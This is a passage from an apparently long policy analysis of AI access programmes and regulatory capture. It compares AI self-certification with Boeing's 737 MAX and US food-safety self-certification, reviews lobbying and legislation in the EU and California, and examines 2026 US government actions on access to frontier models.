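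The weakest area was the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Companies averaged 17% there, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. This area matters most for access programmes, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without applying for access and can remove its safeguards. The study could count only what companies made public, and they have good reasons not to publish details of their defences, so a low score does not prove that a company's security was bad.

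The study's main criticism is that the commitments were often vaguely worded and that nobody set up a way to monitor them or inform the public about progress. More than two years later, it was still highly uncertain what many companies had done. The 2026 accord fixes part of this by adding an auditor. But the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, so a hospital deciding whether to rely on Claude or Astra may never see the findings.

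These scores are out of date, since the study predates both Glasswing and Daybreak. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation, later gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ in its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, the highest grade of any developer. The index graded safety practices in general, so it does not show whether companies had become better at keeping promises.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

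The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft's design before airlines can fly it. It has too few engineers to check everything, so the law lets it delegate much of the work. From 2009, a broad authorisation let Boeing's own employees check designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing selected and paid them, and they reported to its managers.

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX, which pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. Late in development, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings caused MCAS to repeatedly push down the noses of two airliners. Both crashed, killing 346 people.

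An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. A House committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated unexpectedly, and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this test result. Official guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the responding employees who did the delegated work reported undue pressure.

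The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour. This is closer to regulatory capture than anything in OpenAI's rating of Astra, because the officials involved had the power to refuse. In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with prosecutors, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

AI developers have a similar advantage in knowledge. OpenAI's staff understand Astra far better than any official, and they work for a company racing its competitors, as Boeing was racing Airbus. AI developers can also make late changes, as Boeing did with MCAS. If a developer trains a model further or loosens its filters after a government institute has tested it, the results may no longer apply. An agreement for only one test before release would not cover such changes, so it helps that the American centre can also assess models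 later.

Boeing's case differs from AI self-certification in two ways. Boeing worked to detailed public standards under a regulator that could ground its aircraft, and did so for 20 months after the second crash. An American AI developer that declares its model safe is not exercising delegated power, because no federal agency has that power to delegate. Aviation's failure therefore shows that oversight fails when the regulator knows only what the company chooses to report, not that public oversight is useless.

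A developer's wrong declaration could also go unnoticed for much longer than Boeing's did. Investigators recovered the flight recorders and traced both crashes to MCAS within months. But if a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital may never learn which model it was, or whether any model was involved.

Congress kept delegation after the crashes, but a December 2020 law requires the FAA to approve each employee a manufacturer selects for this work and forbids managers to interfere with it. AI auditing could adopt the same idea without a large new agency. Developers would pay for the audits, but a public body would approve the auditors, who would report any pressure from a company directly to that body.

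### Food ingredients that firms declare safe

American food law allows a purer form of self-certification. Since 1958, companies have needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for new food additives unless qualified experts generally recognise the substance as safe for its intended use. Congress meant the exception for familiar ingredients such as salt and vinegar, but companies have also used it for new ones.

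A company can decide for itself that a food ingredient is "generally recognized as safe" and start selling it. Under a rule the FDA finalized in 2016, the company doesn't have to notify the agency. If it does and the FDA raises doubts, the company can ask the FDA to stop the evaluation. It may still sell the ingredient, though the FDA could challenge it later.

In a 2013 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Neltner and colleagues examined the 451 notices that companies sent to the FDA between 1997 and 2012. An employee of the manufacturer made the safety judgement in 22% of cases, an employee of a consulting firm hired by the manufacturer in 13%, and an expert panel chosen by the manufacturer or its consultants in 64%. The study covered only companies that chose to notify the FDA, and we can't assume that the others were more careful.

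In 2022 nearly 400 people reported falling ill after eating a lentil dish from the company Daily Harvest, which identified tara flour, one of the ingredients, as the cause. The FDA concluded in 2024 that tara flour did not meet the standard for being generally recognized as safe, though it did not establish that the flour had caused the illnesses. The agency examined the flour's safety only after people had eaten it, whereas an approval process would have required the evidence beforehand. In March 2025 the US health secretary told the FDA to explore ending self-certification by companies that do not notify the agency.

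The weakness that carries over most clearly from the food industry is that companies choose their own experts. Under the White House accord, each developer picks its own auditor, much as food companies pick their panels. An honest panel may well reach the right answer, but a company that dislikes one panel's view can look for another, and outsiders would see only the favourable opinion.

Food companies must at least meet an outside standard. A substance qualifies only if experts generally consider it safe, so the FDA can cite published research and object. AI experts have no comparable agreement on how safe a model must be before release, and a developer can satisfy its own framework even if most of them disagree. A food ingredient also behaves the same way for every company that buys it, but a model's danger depends on who is using it and which filters are on, so an AI regulator would have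 to assess the access programme as well as the model.

Frontier developers already face a stricter notice requirement than food companies. California requires them to publish a report with each new model, even one they give only to selected partners, so state officials don't have to wait for an accident to learn that the model exists. Officials would still have to ask the developer who its partners are and how it checked them.

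## Evidence that AI companies shape the rules that bind them

The critics' fourth premise is that voluntary access programmes displace binding rules. The programmes began only in 2026, so there is little direct evidence of their effect on legislation. Researchers know more about how AI companies influence policy more generally, and whether that influence amounts to capture.

### Interviews, hearings and public comments

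*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, with AI policy experts from Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

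| Channel of influence | How it works | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agenda-setting** | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| **Advocacy** | Lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| **Academic capture** | Funding research or controlling the computing power it needs | 10 |
| **Information management** | Withholding information or releasing only favourable examples | 9 |
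| **Status** | Benefiting from officials' respect for technical skill or fame | 7 |
| **Media capture** | Influencing press coverage | 7 |
| **Donations and gifts** | Supporting candidates; offering speaking engagements | 4 |
| **Information overload** | Sending officials more than they can check | 1 |

Agenda-setting matters most for access programmes. One expert thought voluntary schemes, such as Anthropic's safety policy and the White House commitments of 2023, had in effect set the agenda for regulation. Another thought companies used such schemes to show lawmakers that they were being thoughtful. Wei and colleagues add that this is not always harmful and self-regulation can often be beneficial.

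Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy had been captured. A majority feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of those three doubted that companies wanted such barriers, because they had not yet turned AI into a successful business, though they have since done so.

The interviews are valuable because much lobbying happens in private, and these experts had seen some of it. But the numbers show only how many experts considered a channel important, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. The prepared list may also have prompted some answers. When Wei and colleagues asked what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 different goals. Capture is harder to prove when even experts disagree about what the public interest requires.

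If companies set the agenda, lawmakers may repeat their arguments. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for this in six hearings of a Senate subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. Senators and witnesses from technology companies shared three ideas: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies promote American values by developing it.

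Leach's best example concerns AI's benefits. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer and tackle climate change, but that current systems could not. At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out Altman's caveat about current systems.

Another example is less convincing. Leach presents an NVIDIA executive's remark that the AI genie was out of the bottle, then shows Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third, so Booker was using a common cliché rather than repeating the executive.

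Senators who shared the industry's language still proposed strict rules. Blumenthal said at the second hearing that a pause in AI development would not happen. Yet in September 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license the developers of powerful models. Congress did not adopt the proposal, but the reason is not clear from the hearings.

Written comments to federal agencies offer a fuller record. Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI, removed short and duplicate ones, and analysed the remaining 2,664. For comments of the same length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as individual companies did. Universities cited research about eight times as often as companies did.

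This is evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with studies, but it does not rule out information capture. A company can send 50 pages of technical claims without citations, and the agency's staff would still have to check them. Tran and colleagues also could not test whether comments changed policy, since many of the proposals had not led to a rule. They cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text, so these references are a poor measure of influence.

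In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) defined 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They state that they did not measure how much capture occurs, and the total cannot serve as such a measure because it depends heavily on which articles they chose. They drew 25 articles from a collection that experts had assembled on the subject, and 75 from Reuters coverage around three AI summits and the negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second.

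Two people labelled each article. Before discussing their differences, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. The list of mechanisms is also very broad, and includes exaggerating what a product can do, complaining about unfair rules and disregarding existing law. A company that breaks copyright law has not thereby changed the law or won over the official who enforces it. The list is a good guide to where investigators should look, but most of its entries fall well short of the standard of proof that Carpenter and Moss set.

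Two works from 2025 make more theoretical arguments. Tran and colleagues summarise Yew and Judge's *Anti-Regulatory AI* as showing that technical claims about safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. Dickinson cites Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* on why AI is prone to capture. An access programme could well fit Yew and Judge's pattern, because it is a safety measure that the company designs and runs. These arguments give reasons to expect capture, but finding an example of it requires following particular laws from proposal to final text.

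### Lobbying and campaign money

The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85% of them, according to a count by the campaign group Public Citizen that Wei and colleagues cite. One of their interviewees said that 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry.

Federal disclosures show that the new developers quickly increased their lobbying spending. OpenAI reported $260,000 in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000 over the same period. In 2025 each spent about $3 million. Meta reported over $24 million in 2024, although that covered all its business, not only AI.

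Much larger sums go into elections. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. Super PACs may spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future opposes strict state regulation of AI, and its first announced target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

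This spending is good evidence that companies and their leaders intend to influence policy, which is part of proving capture. It does not show that they succeeded, because donors often support politicians who already agree with them. The money also went to opposing sides, so the AI industry was not acting as a single interest, and any charge of capture has to specify which companies wanted which rule.

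### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no special rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament wanted to add binding duties for their developers. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties for breaking them. This is the clearest case in AI of governments offering self-regulation instead of a binding rule.

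Companies pressed for lighter rules. Wei and colleagues interviewed experts, two of whom independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs with ties to the French developer Mistral. He lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. Interviewees also described attempts to widen the exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing-power threshold above which the strictest duties apply.

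The proposal for codes without penalties failed. In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on binding duties for all general-purpose models, with lighter ones for many open-source models and stricter ones for the most capable. Lobbying may have weakened these duties, but it did not prevent them. The three governments also had their own reasons to protect European developers, so they may have shared Mistral's position without being persuaded by the company.

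AI companies continued to exert influence while independent experts drafted the code of practice. Birhane and colleagues write that each stage diluted the code until its protections for human rights became optional, though they take this from an earlier account. The code appeared in July 2025, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The final text did not satisfy every company, but companies other than Meta may still have weakened it.

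Companies also campaigned for the EU to simplify the Act, and Birhane and colleagues fault the Commission for adopting this demand uncritically. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the binding duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the industry had wanted. The delay did not cover the duties for frontier models, and the Commission gained its power to fine their developers in August 2026 as planned.

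### California from SB 1047 to AB 1405

California's SB 1047 is the best test of AI companies' influence in the United States, because both houses of the legislature passed it before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill would have covered models that cost over $100 million to train. It would have barred developers from releasing such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable critical harm, such as a mass-casualty attack. Developers would also have had to be able to shut the model down and to hire an independent auditor every year. The maximum fine for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat would have been 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations.

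OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. OpenAI argued that the federal government, not the states, should regulate frontier models. Anthropic said in July 2024 that it would support the bill if lawmakers amended it, and asked them to drop a planned state agency for frontier models and limit the state's power to punish developers before any harm had occurred. Lawmakers made several of the changes. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain of this.

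These amendments are a documented case of a company asking for a weaker rule and getting much of what it asked for. It is less clear whether this harmed the public. Anthropic said that rigid requirements could become outdated in a young field, and a state agency might have written bad rules. But the agency might also have caught a danger before anybody was hurt, which the state cannot do if it can punish companies only after harm.

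The veto was a greater victory for the companies that opposed the bill. Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it regulated models by their size and cost, not by how people used them, which could give the public "a false sense of security". Prominent academics, start-up investors and Democratic members of Congress also opposed it. Companies lobbied for the veto, but we can't tell whether Newsom would have signed the bill without their pressure.

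A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks. A group of experts he had appointed after the veto had recommended more transparency. The new law does not ban unreasonably risky releases or require audits, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it.

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom that California should treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI was explicitly asking for a voluntary commitment to replace a duty under state law. California did not grant the request in that form, but SB 53 lets developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following federal standards that the state has approved.

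In September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which OpenAI and Anthropic both supported. SB 813 began as a plan for state-approved private certifiers, much like the one Ball proposed, and an early version gave certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 covers AI auditors, and an early version required them to enrol with the state.

The companies may have supported these bills because they thought the bills would improve safety, or because they preferred them to stricter ones. Over the whole period, California went from no law on frontier models to several, but it never restored the ban on risky releases that its legislature had approved in 2024. This is more consistent with industry pressure weakening rules than with it preventing them.

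### The federal push to override state laws

A federal law can override state laws, which is called pre-emption. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House that developers get relief from state AI rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government, including on testing their models. This is the most direct offer of its kind because it named both the voluntary arrangement and the binding rules it would replace.

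In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Several large technology companies and investors supported the idea, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed it. In July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. The industry would hardly have lost so badly if it had captured Congress on this question.

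In December 2025 the president signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration considered burdensome. A president cannot repeal a state's statute, so Birhane and colleagues overstate the order's effect when they describe it as banning state-level AI regulations. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act within two weeks of the order, and Illinois passed its own act in 2026.

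Even the FRONTIER Act, which began with a ban on new state duties, may now let stricter state laws survive. By December 2026 the federal push had produced threats and uncertainty but had not removed the states' frontier laws. It may still have led some states to write milder laws or none, but this would be hard to detect because bills that are never introduced leave no record.

### David Sacks's charge against Anthropic

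Critics usually accuse AI companies of keeping regulation weak, but in October 2025 David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pushing for more of it. Responding on X to an essay about the dangers of AI by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, he wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

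Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard but supported SB 53 because Congress had not acted. He said the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, which was a simplification, since smaller frontier developers still have some duties. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

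The suspicion behind Sacks's charge was already familiar. At the first of the Senate hearings in May 2023, Altman proposed that a new agency should license the most powerful models, and critics accused OpenAI of trying to shut out competitors. Wei and colleagues note that most people who write about capture in AI mean this kind of attempt to shut out competitors.

Stigler's theory can support both charges because its test is who gains. Some critics call it capture when a company saves money by opposing a strict law, and others when a company supports a strict law that may cost its competitors more. A company could also do both at once. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do. They would then have little new to pay for, while their competitors would have to catch up.

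We cannot identify the guilty companies with a theory that treats every position a company takes as proof of guilt. Better evidence would come from details we would expect under one explanation but not another.

| Question | If the company wants a barrier | If the company wants weak rules | Anthropic's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays for the rule?** | Small competitors pay as much as large companies, or nearly so | Nobody pays much | SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on large developers, including Anthropic |
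| **Which amendments does it seek?** | Wider coverage and fixed costs that small companies struggle to meet | Narrower duties and less enforcement | It asked for less enforcement in SB 1047 |
| **Does the rule demand more than the company already does?** | Only of its competitors | Of hardly anyone | SB 53 requires a published safety framework, which Anthropic already had |
| **What does it say in private?** | It argues against exemptions | It opposes rules it supports in public | Not publicly known |

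Little public evidence supports Sacks's charge as it applies to start-ups. A company training a frontier model already spends so much on computing that the cost of publishing a safety framework is unlikely to keep it out of the market. One economist told Wei and colleagues that regulatory barriers to entry do not apply to "billion-dollar training runs". Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047 are also hard to explain as an attempt to build a barrier, since they reduced the burden on every developer the bill covered.

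Anthropic may have had some commercial motives. SB 53 may have cost it less than it cost a large competitor without a similar framework, which fits the staffer's explanation. A reputation for safety also helps Anthropic sell Claude to banks and hospitals. But to prove regulatory capture, a critic would have to show that the law was worse for the public than the likely alternative, and Sacks did not try to show this in his post.

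People who allege regulatory capture can have interests too. The LessWrong post *reverse regulatory capture* uses that phrase for an industry that complains of capture in order to oppose regulation. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some corporate accusations, and their examples include statements by Andreessen Horowitz, which later helped fund Leading the Future. The firm's interest does not make its accusation false, but it is a reason to ask for supporting evidence.

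Some opponents of AI-specific law apply the theory of regulatory capture more evenly. Dickinson expects large technology companies to shape any law written for their products, and would rely instead on general law, such as liability for harm. Ball argues that a central AI regulator would face pressure both from AI companies and from professions that AI threatens, including lawyers, teachers and doctors. A strict rule on medical AI, for instance, might protect doctors' incomes more than patients. These are good arguments for designing a regulator carefully, but they do not show that it is better to let developers decide who gets access, because developers would then control the decision directly, without needing to influence a regulator.

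### How self-regulation can forestall a law

The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett explained in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000) why a company may adopt stricter standards than the law requires. In their model, companies first choose how much to do voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether to campaign for a law, which costs them time and money. If citizens campaign, both sides try to influence the lawmakers, who set a binding standard.

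A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose a law would be worth $100 million to the public, and the campaign to pass it would cost $30 million. If companies do nothing, the public campaigns and ends up $70 million better off. If companies offer a voluntary programme worth $70 million, a campaign would bring only $30 million in extra benefits, which is no more than it costs. The public therefore has no reason to start one. In symbols, companies can forestall a law worth L with a programme worth V if

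L − V ≤ C,

where C is the cost of campaigning.

In this example the law does not pass, but the public still gains $70 million, and the companies avoid a stricter standard and the cost of fighting it. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett identify conditions under which self-regulation makes both sides better off in this way.

In the same example, the public gets less when campaigning is more expensive. If a campaign costs $60 million, a programme worth $40 million is enough to prevent the law. If it costs more than $100 million, companies need not offer anything. An access programme protects millions of people who have never heard of it and would struggle to organise, so the model predicts that a fairly modest programme could prevent a law. But if lawmakers would have acted without a costly public campaign, a voluntary programme worth $70 million would give the public $30 million less than the law would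 have.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested their idea on releases of toxic chemicals in American states. They measured the threat of regulation by membership of conservation groups, and found that a greater threat led companies to cut their releases by more. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, found something similar inside technology companies. The 26 AI ethics employees they interviewed had little authority over products, but could persuade product teams to make changes by pointing to regulation. The employees had more trouble with concerns that did not affect compliance or product quality.

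Both studies suggest that companies regulate themselves better when they expect a law. If a voluntary programme made that law seem unnecessary, the company would have less reason to keep the programme strong. The model also assumes that the public can judge how good the programme is. The quantities of toxic releases are published, but Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish how many applicants they refuse or why. The public could easily mistake a weak access programme for a strong one and accept it.

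To show that an access programme has deterred legislation, a critic would need to find a lawmaker who cited one as a reason not to legislate. None of the studies discussed here reports such a case, but this is weak evidence because the interviews and Senate hearings took place before the first access programmes began. It is unclear whether any lawmaker has given this reason since April 2026. Evidence could be found in committee debates, veto messages and statements by the sponsors of failed bills.

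Lawmakers kept legislating after the programmes started. In 2026 Illinois adopted compulsory audits and California adopted SB 813 and AB 1405. But the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois let developers choose their users. Lawmakers may have thought that the companies were handling access well enough, or they may not have considered it because most of these bills took shape before anyone had heard of Mythos. Only the first explanation would mean that the voluntary programmes had displaced regulation. OpenAI's 2025 proposals show that at least one developer wanted voluntary commitments to replace binding duties, but the proposals concerned testing and safety standards, not access.

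## The US government's part in deciding who gets access

Legislators left access decisions to the developers in 2026, but the president did not. In April, Anthropic told officials about Claude Mythos Preview and then chose its own partners. By the end of June, the Commerce Department had forced two newer Anthropic models offline, and OpenAI was offering GPT‑5.6 only to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. The critics' second premise, that the developer decides by its own criteria and answers to no outside body, was no longer fully true.

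The administration had begun by removing Biden-era rules that required safety reviews of frontier models, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. On 6 May 2026 the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wrote that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" in AI and cybersecurity, as reported in Bloomberg's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). Four weeks later, President Trump signed an order allowing officials to help choose which organisations get the strongest models first.

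### What Executive Order 14409 provides

An executive order instructs federal agencies. It cannot impose new duties on companies unless a statute already gives the president that power, as the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, therefore relies on developers to take part voluntarily. The text, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a process with four elements:

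1. Officials develop a classified benchmark, a secret way of testing how well models can hack. They also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides whether a particular model qualifies.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on will be covered.
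3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select the partners that get early access, in order to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, although some accounts place them before the public launch. If Anthropic had followed this process with Mythos Preview, officials could have had the model from early March and helped decide whether Cisco or JPMorganChase got it in April. The order sets no minimum period for the government's review and no waiting time between the release to partners and the public launch.

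According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, a draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days for the review, but some industry officials had pushed for 14.

The order defines a covered model by what it can do, whereas the state laws on frontier models use the computing power spent on training. De Mooy explains the trade-off. A developer can work out how much computing power it will use before training begins, so it knows whether a law will apply. But it can also stay just below the limit, or give a smaller model dangerous skills through cheap further training. A test of ability would identify such a model, but a developer that doesn't know the threshold can't predict the result.

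The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the Treasury runs with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and infrastructure operators. It is meant to coordinate the search for flaws, check the findings and decide which repairs are most urgent. Coordination could prevent much wasted work. If five companies search the same program with similar models, its maintainers may receive five reports of one error while another program goes unexamined. The order set a deadline of 2 July for the clearinghouse, and the administration launched it in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle.

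CISA must also make it easier for operators such as "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" to get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Developers have the least commercial reason to serve these organisations. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the order relies on existing budgets rather than new money, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse.

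Two clauses limit the order's legal effect. Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or other compulsory approval for new models. Section 5(c) provides that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a hospital that officials left off the list of partners could not use it to sue. But section 3(c) does not remove any power officials already had under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one such power within ten days.

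### The export controls on Anthropic

On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. War on the Rocks, a security policy publication, reports that in the previous 24 hours security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about it.

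The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that Gartner, a research firm, called this the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using. A group of cybersecurity leaders organised by the security expert Alex Stamos asked the administration to reverse the decision. Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on why the US should lift its Fable and Mythos* reports that the episode alarmed foreign governments, because it suggested that the United States might withdraw access to advanced models case by case.

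The shutdown lasted nineteen days by De Mooy's count, so it ended about 1 July. Before the Commerce Department lifted the controls, it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, according to a Russian news summary, Mail.ru's *CNBC узнал о планах Белого дома регулировать доступ компаний к ИИ-моделям*. For that short period, Anthropic needed the government's permission to serve even customers it had already accepted. The company had no choice about taking part, which contradicts the critics' second premise more plainly than anything in Executive Order 14409.

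### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT‑5.6

OpenAI launched GPT‑5.6 on 26 June, two weeks after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. It had planned to make the model widely available at once, but announced that at the government's request it would begin with "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". Altman called this "bad news". Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a memo in which he told employees that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model".

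Press reports described stronger government control. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, wrote that the government must first clear each customer, and Semafor called the customers "government-approved users". OpenAI's statement does not go that far, because a company can share a list of customers without asking for permission. But on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. If OpenAI was waiting for that signal, the government was in practice deciding when the public could use the model.

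It is less clear whether OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. An unnamed source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. So OpenAI may have intended to cooperate anyway, although the shutdown must have made it harder to refuse.

### The CNBC report and the secret framework

On 17 July, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the government had taken new steps to decide which organisations could use the latest models. A White House official denied that the government approves AI releases by private companies. The official told CNBC that testing with government experts was voluntary and that companies alone decided when and how widely to release a model.

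Later summaries of CNBC's report disagree about whether future releases will require the government's explicit approval of partners. Webull's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* states that they "could", while The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* states that they "will". The more cautious version fits later events better. Since October, Anthropic has reviewed new applicants for its Specialized tier with the US government, but it decides on the two lower tiers itself. OpenAI's account of how it cleared GPT‑6 Astra for release in September does not mention needing any outside body's approval. Officials have therefore gained a part in some of the most sensitive decisions, but the companies' accounts do not show that they have a general veto.

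The administration finished the framework for Executive Order 14409 by the early-August deadline. The administration would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went over it with companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details.

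Some details of the framework have leaked. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), citing Axios, reports that it covers only closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, and exempts open-source ones. Developers place a new model in a secure environment, and their employees can make only limited use of it during the 30-day review. If this is accurate, the review hinders developers, who increasingly use their latest models to write code and build the next ones.

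The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Adam Conner (2026) asked in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to the UK's AI Security Institute, which depends on developers for access to their models.

In the autumn the administration turned to other matters. On 4 October Trump announced a group of senior officials called the Super Intelligence Force, which is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. Crowell & Moring list critical infrastructure providers among those the group will consult. According to Baker Botts, the group is also considering whether existing liability law can hold AI companies accountable. The December deadlines under the White House accord do not concern access.

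### The argument over de facto licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case against the new arrangements. It was published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank where Conner is a vice president. De facto licensing means government approval that no statute requires but that firms treat as necessary before release. Conner accepts that no single step created such a system, but he argues that the steps together did, because the export controls on Anthropic showed every other developer what could happen to a company that resisted. OpenAI then limited GPT‑5.6 at the government's request and released it widely only after officials agreed.

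He also calls the export controls a "stark contradiction" of the promise in section 3(c) not to create a licensing requirement. The criticism is fair politically but weaker legally, because the section leaves the Commerce Department's older powers in place. The controls also went beyond de facto licensing, since Anthropic legally needed a licence to serve foreigners. It lost its American customers as well because it could not tell them apart from foreign ones.

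Other critics focus on the lack of rules. Alan Rozenshtein, also writing in Lawfare, argues that the government has enormous power to treat frontier AI as a matter of national security, but no coherent legal framework for deciding when and by what standard to use it (his argument is summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, 2026). Executive Order 14409 does not fill this gap, because a developer that follows its voluntary process gets no guarantee against Commerce Department action on its model.

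The administration's defenders can reply that governments have long reviewed dual-use technology. The Congressional Research Service compares covered frontier models to the sensors, lasers and aircraft electronics included in the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which countries coordinate export controls. If the government had a model a month before anyone else, it could find dangerous uses in time to prevent them. De Mooy considers such a review reasonable in principle. Even Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

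An analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, which usually opposes regulation, told The Register that the order was imperfect but "a step in the right direction" (*Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*). He, too, was concerned about the lack of clear criteria for covered models.

If anything, a voluntary review may give the government too little control. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review will miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

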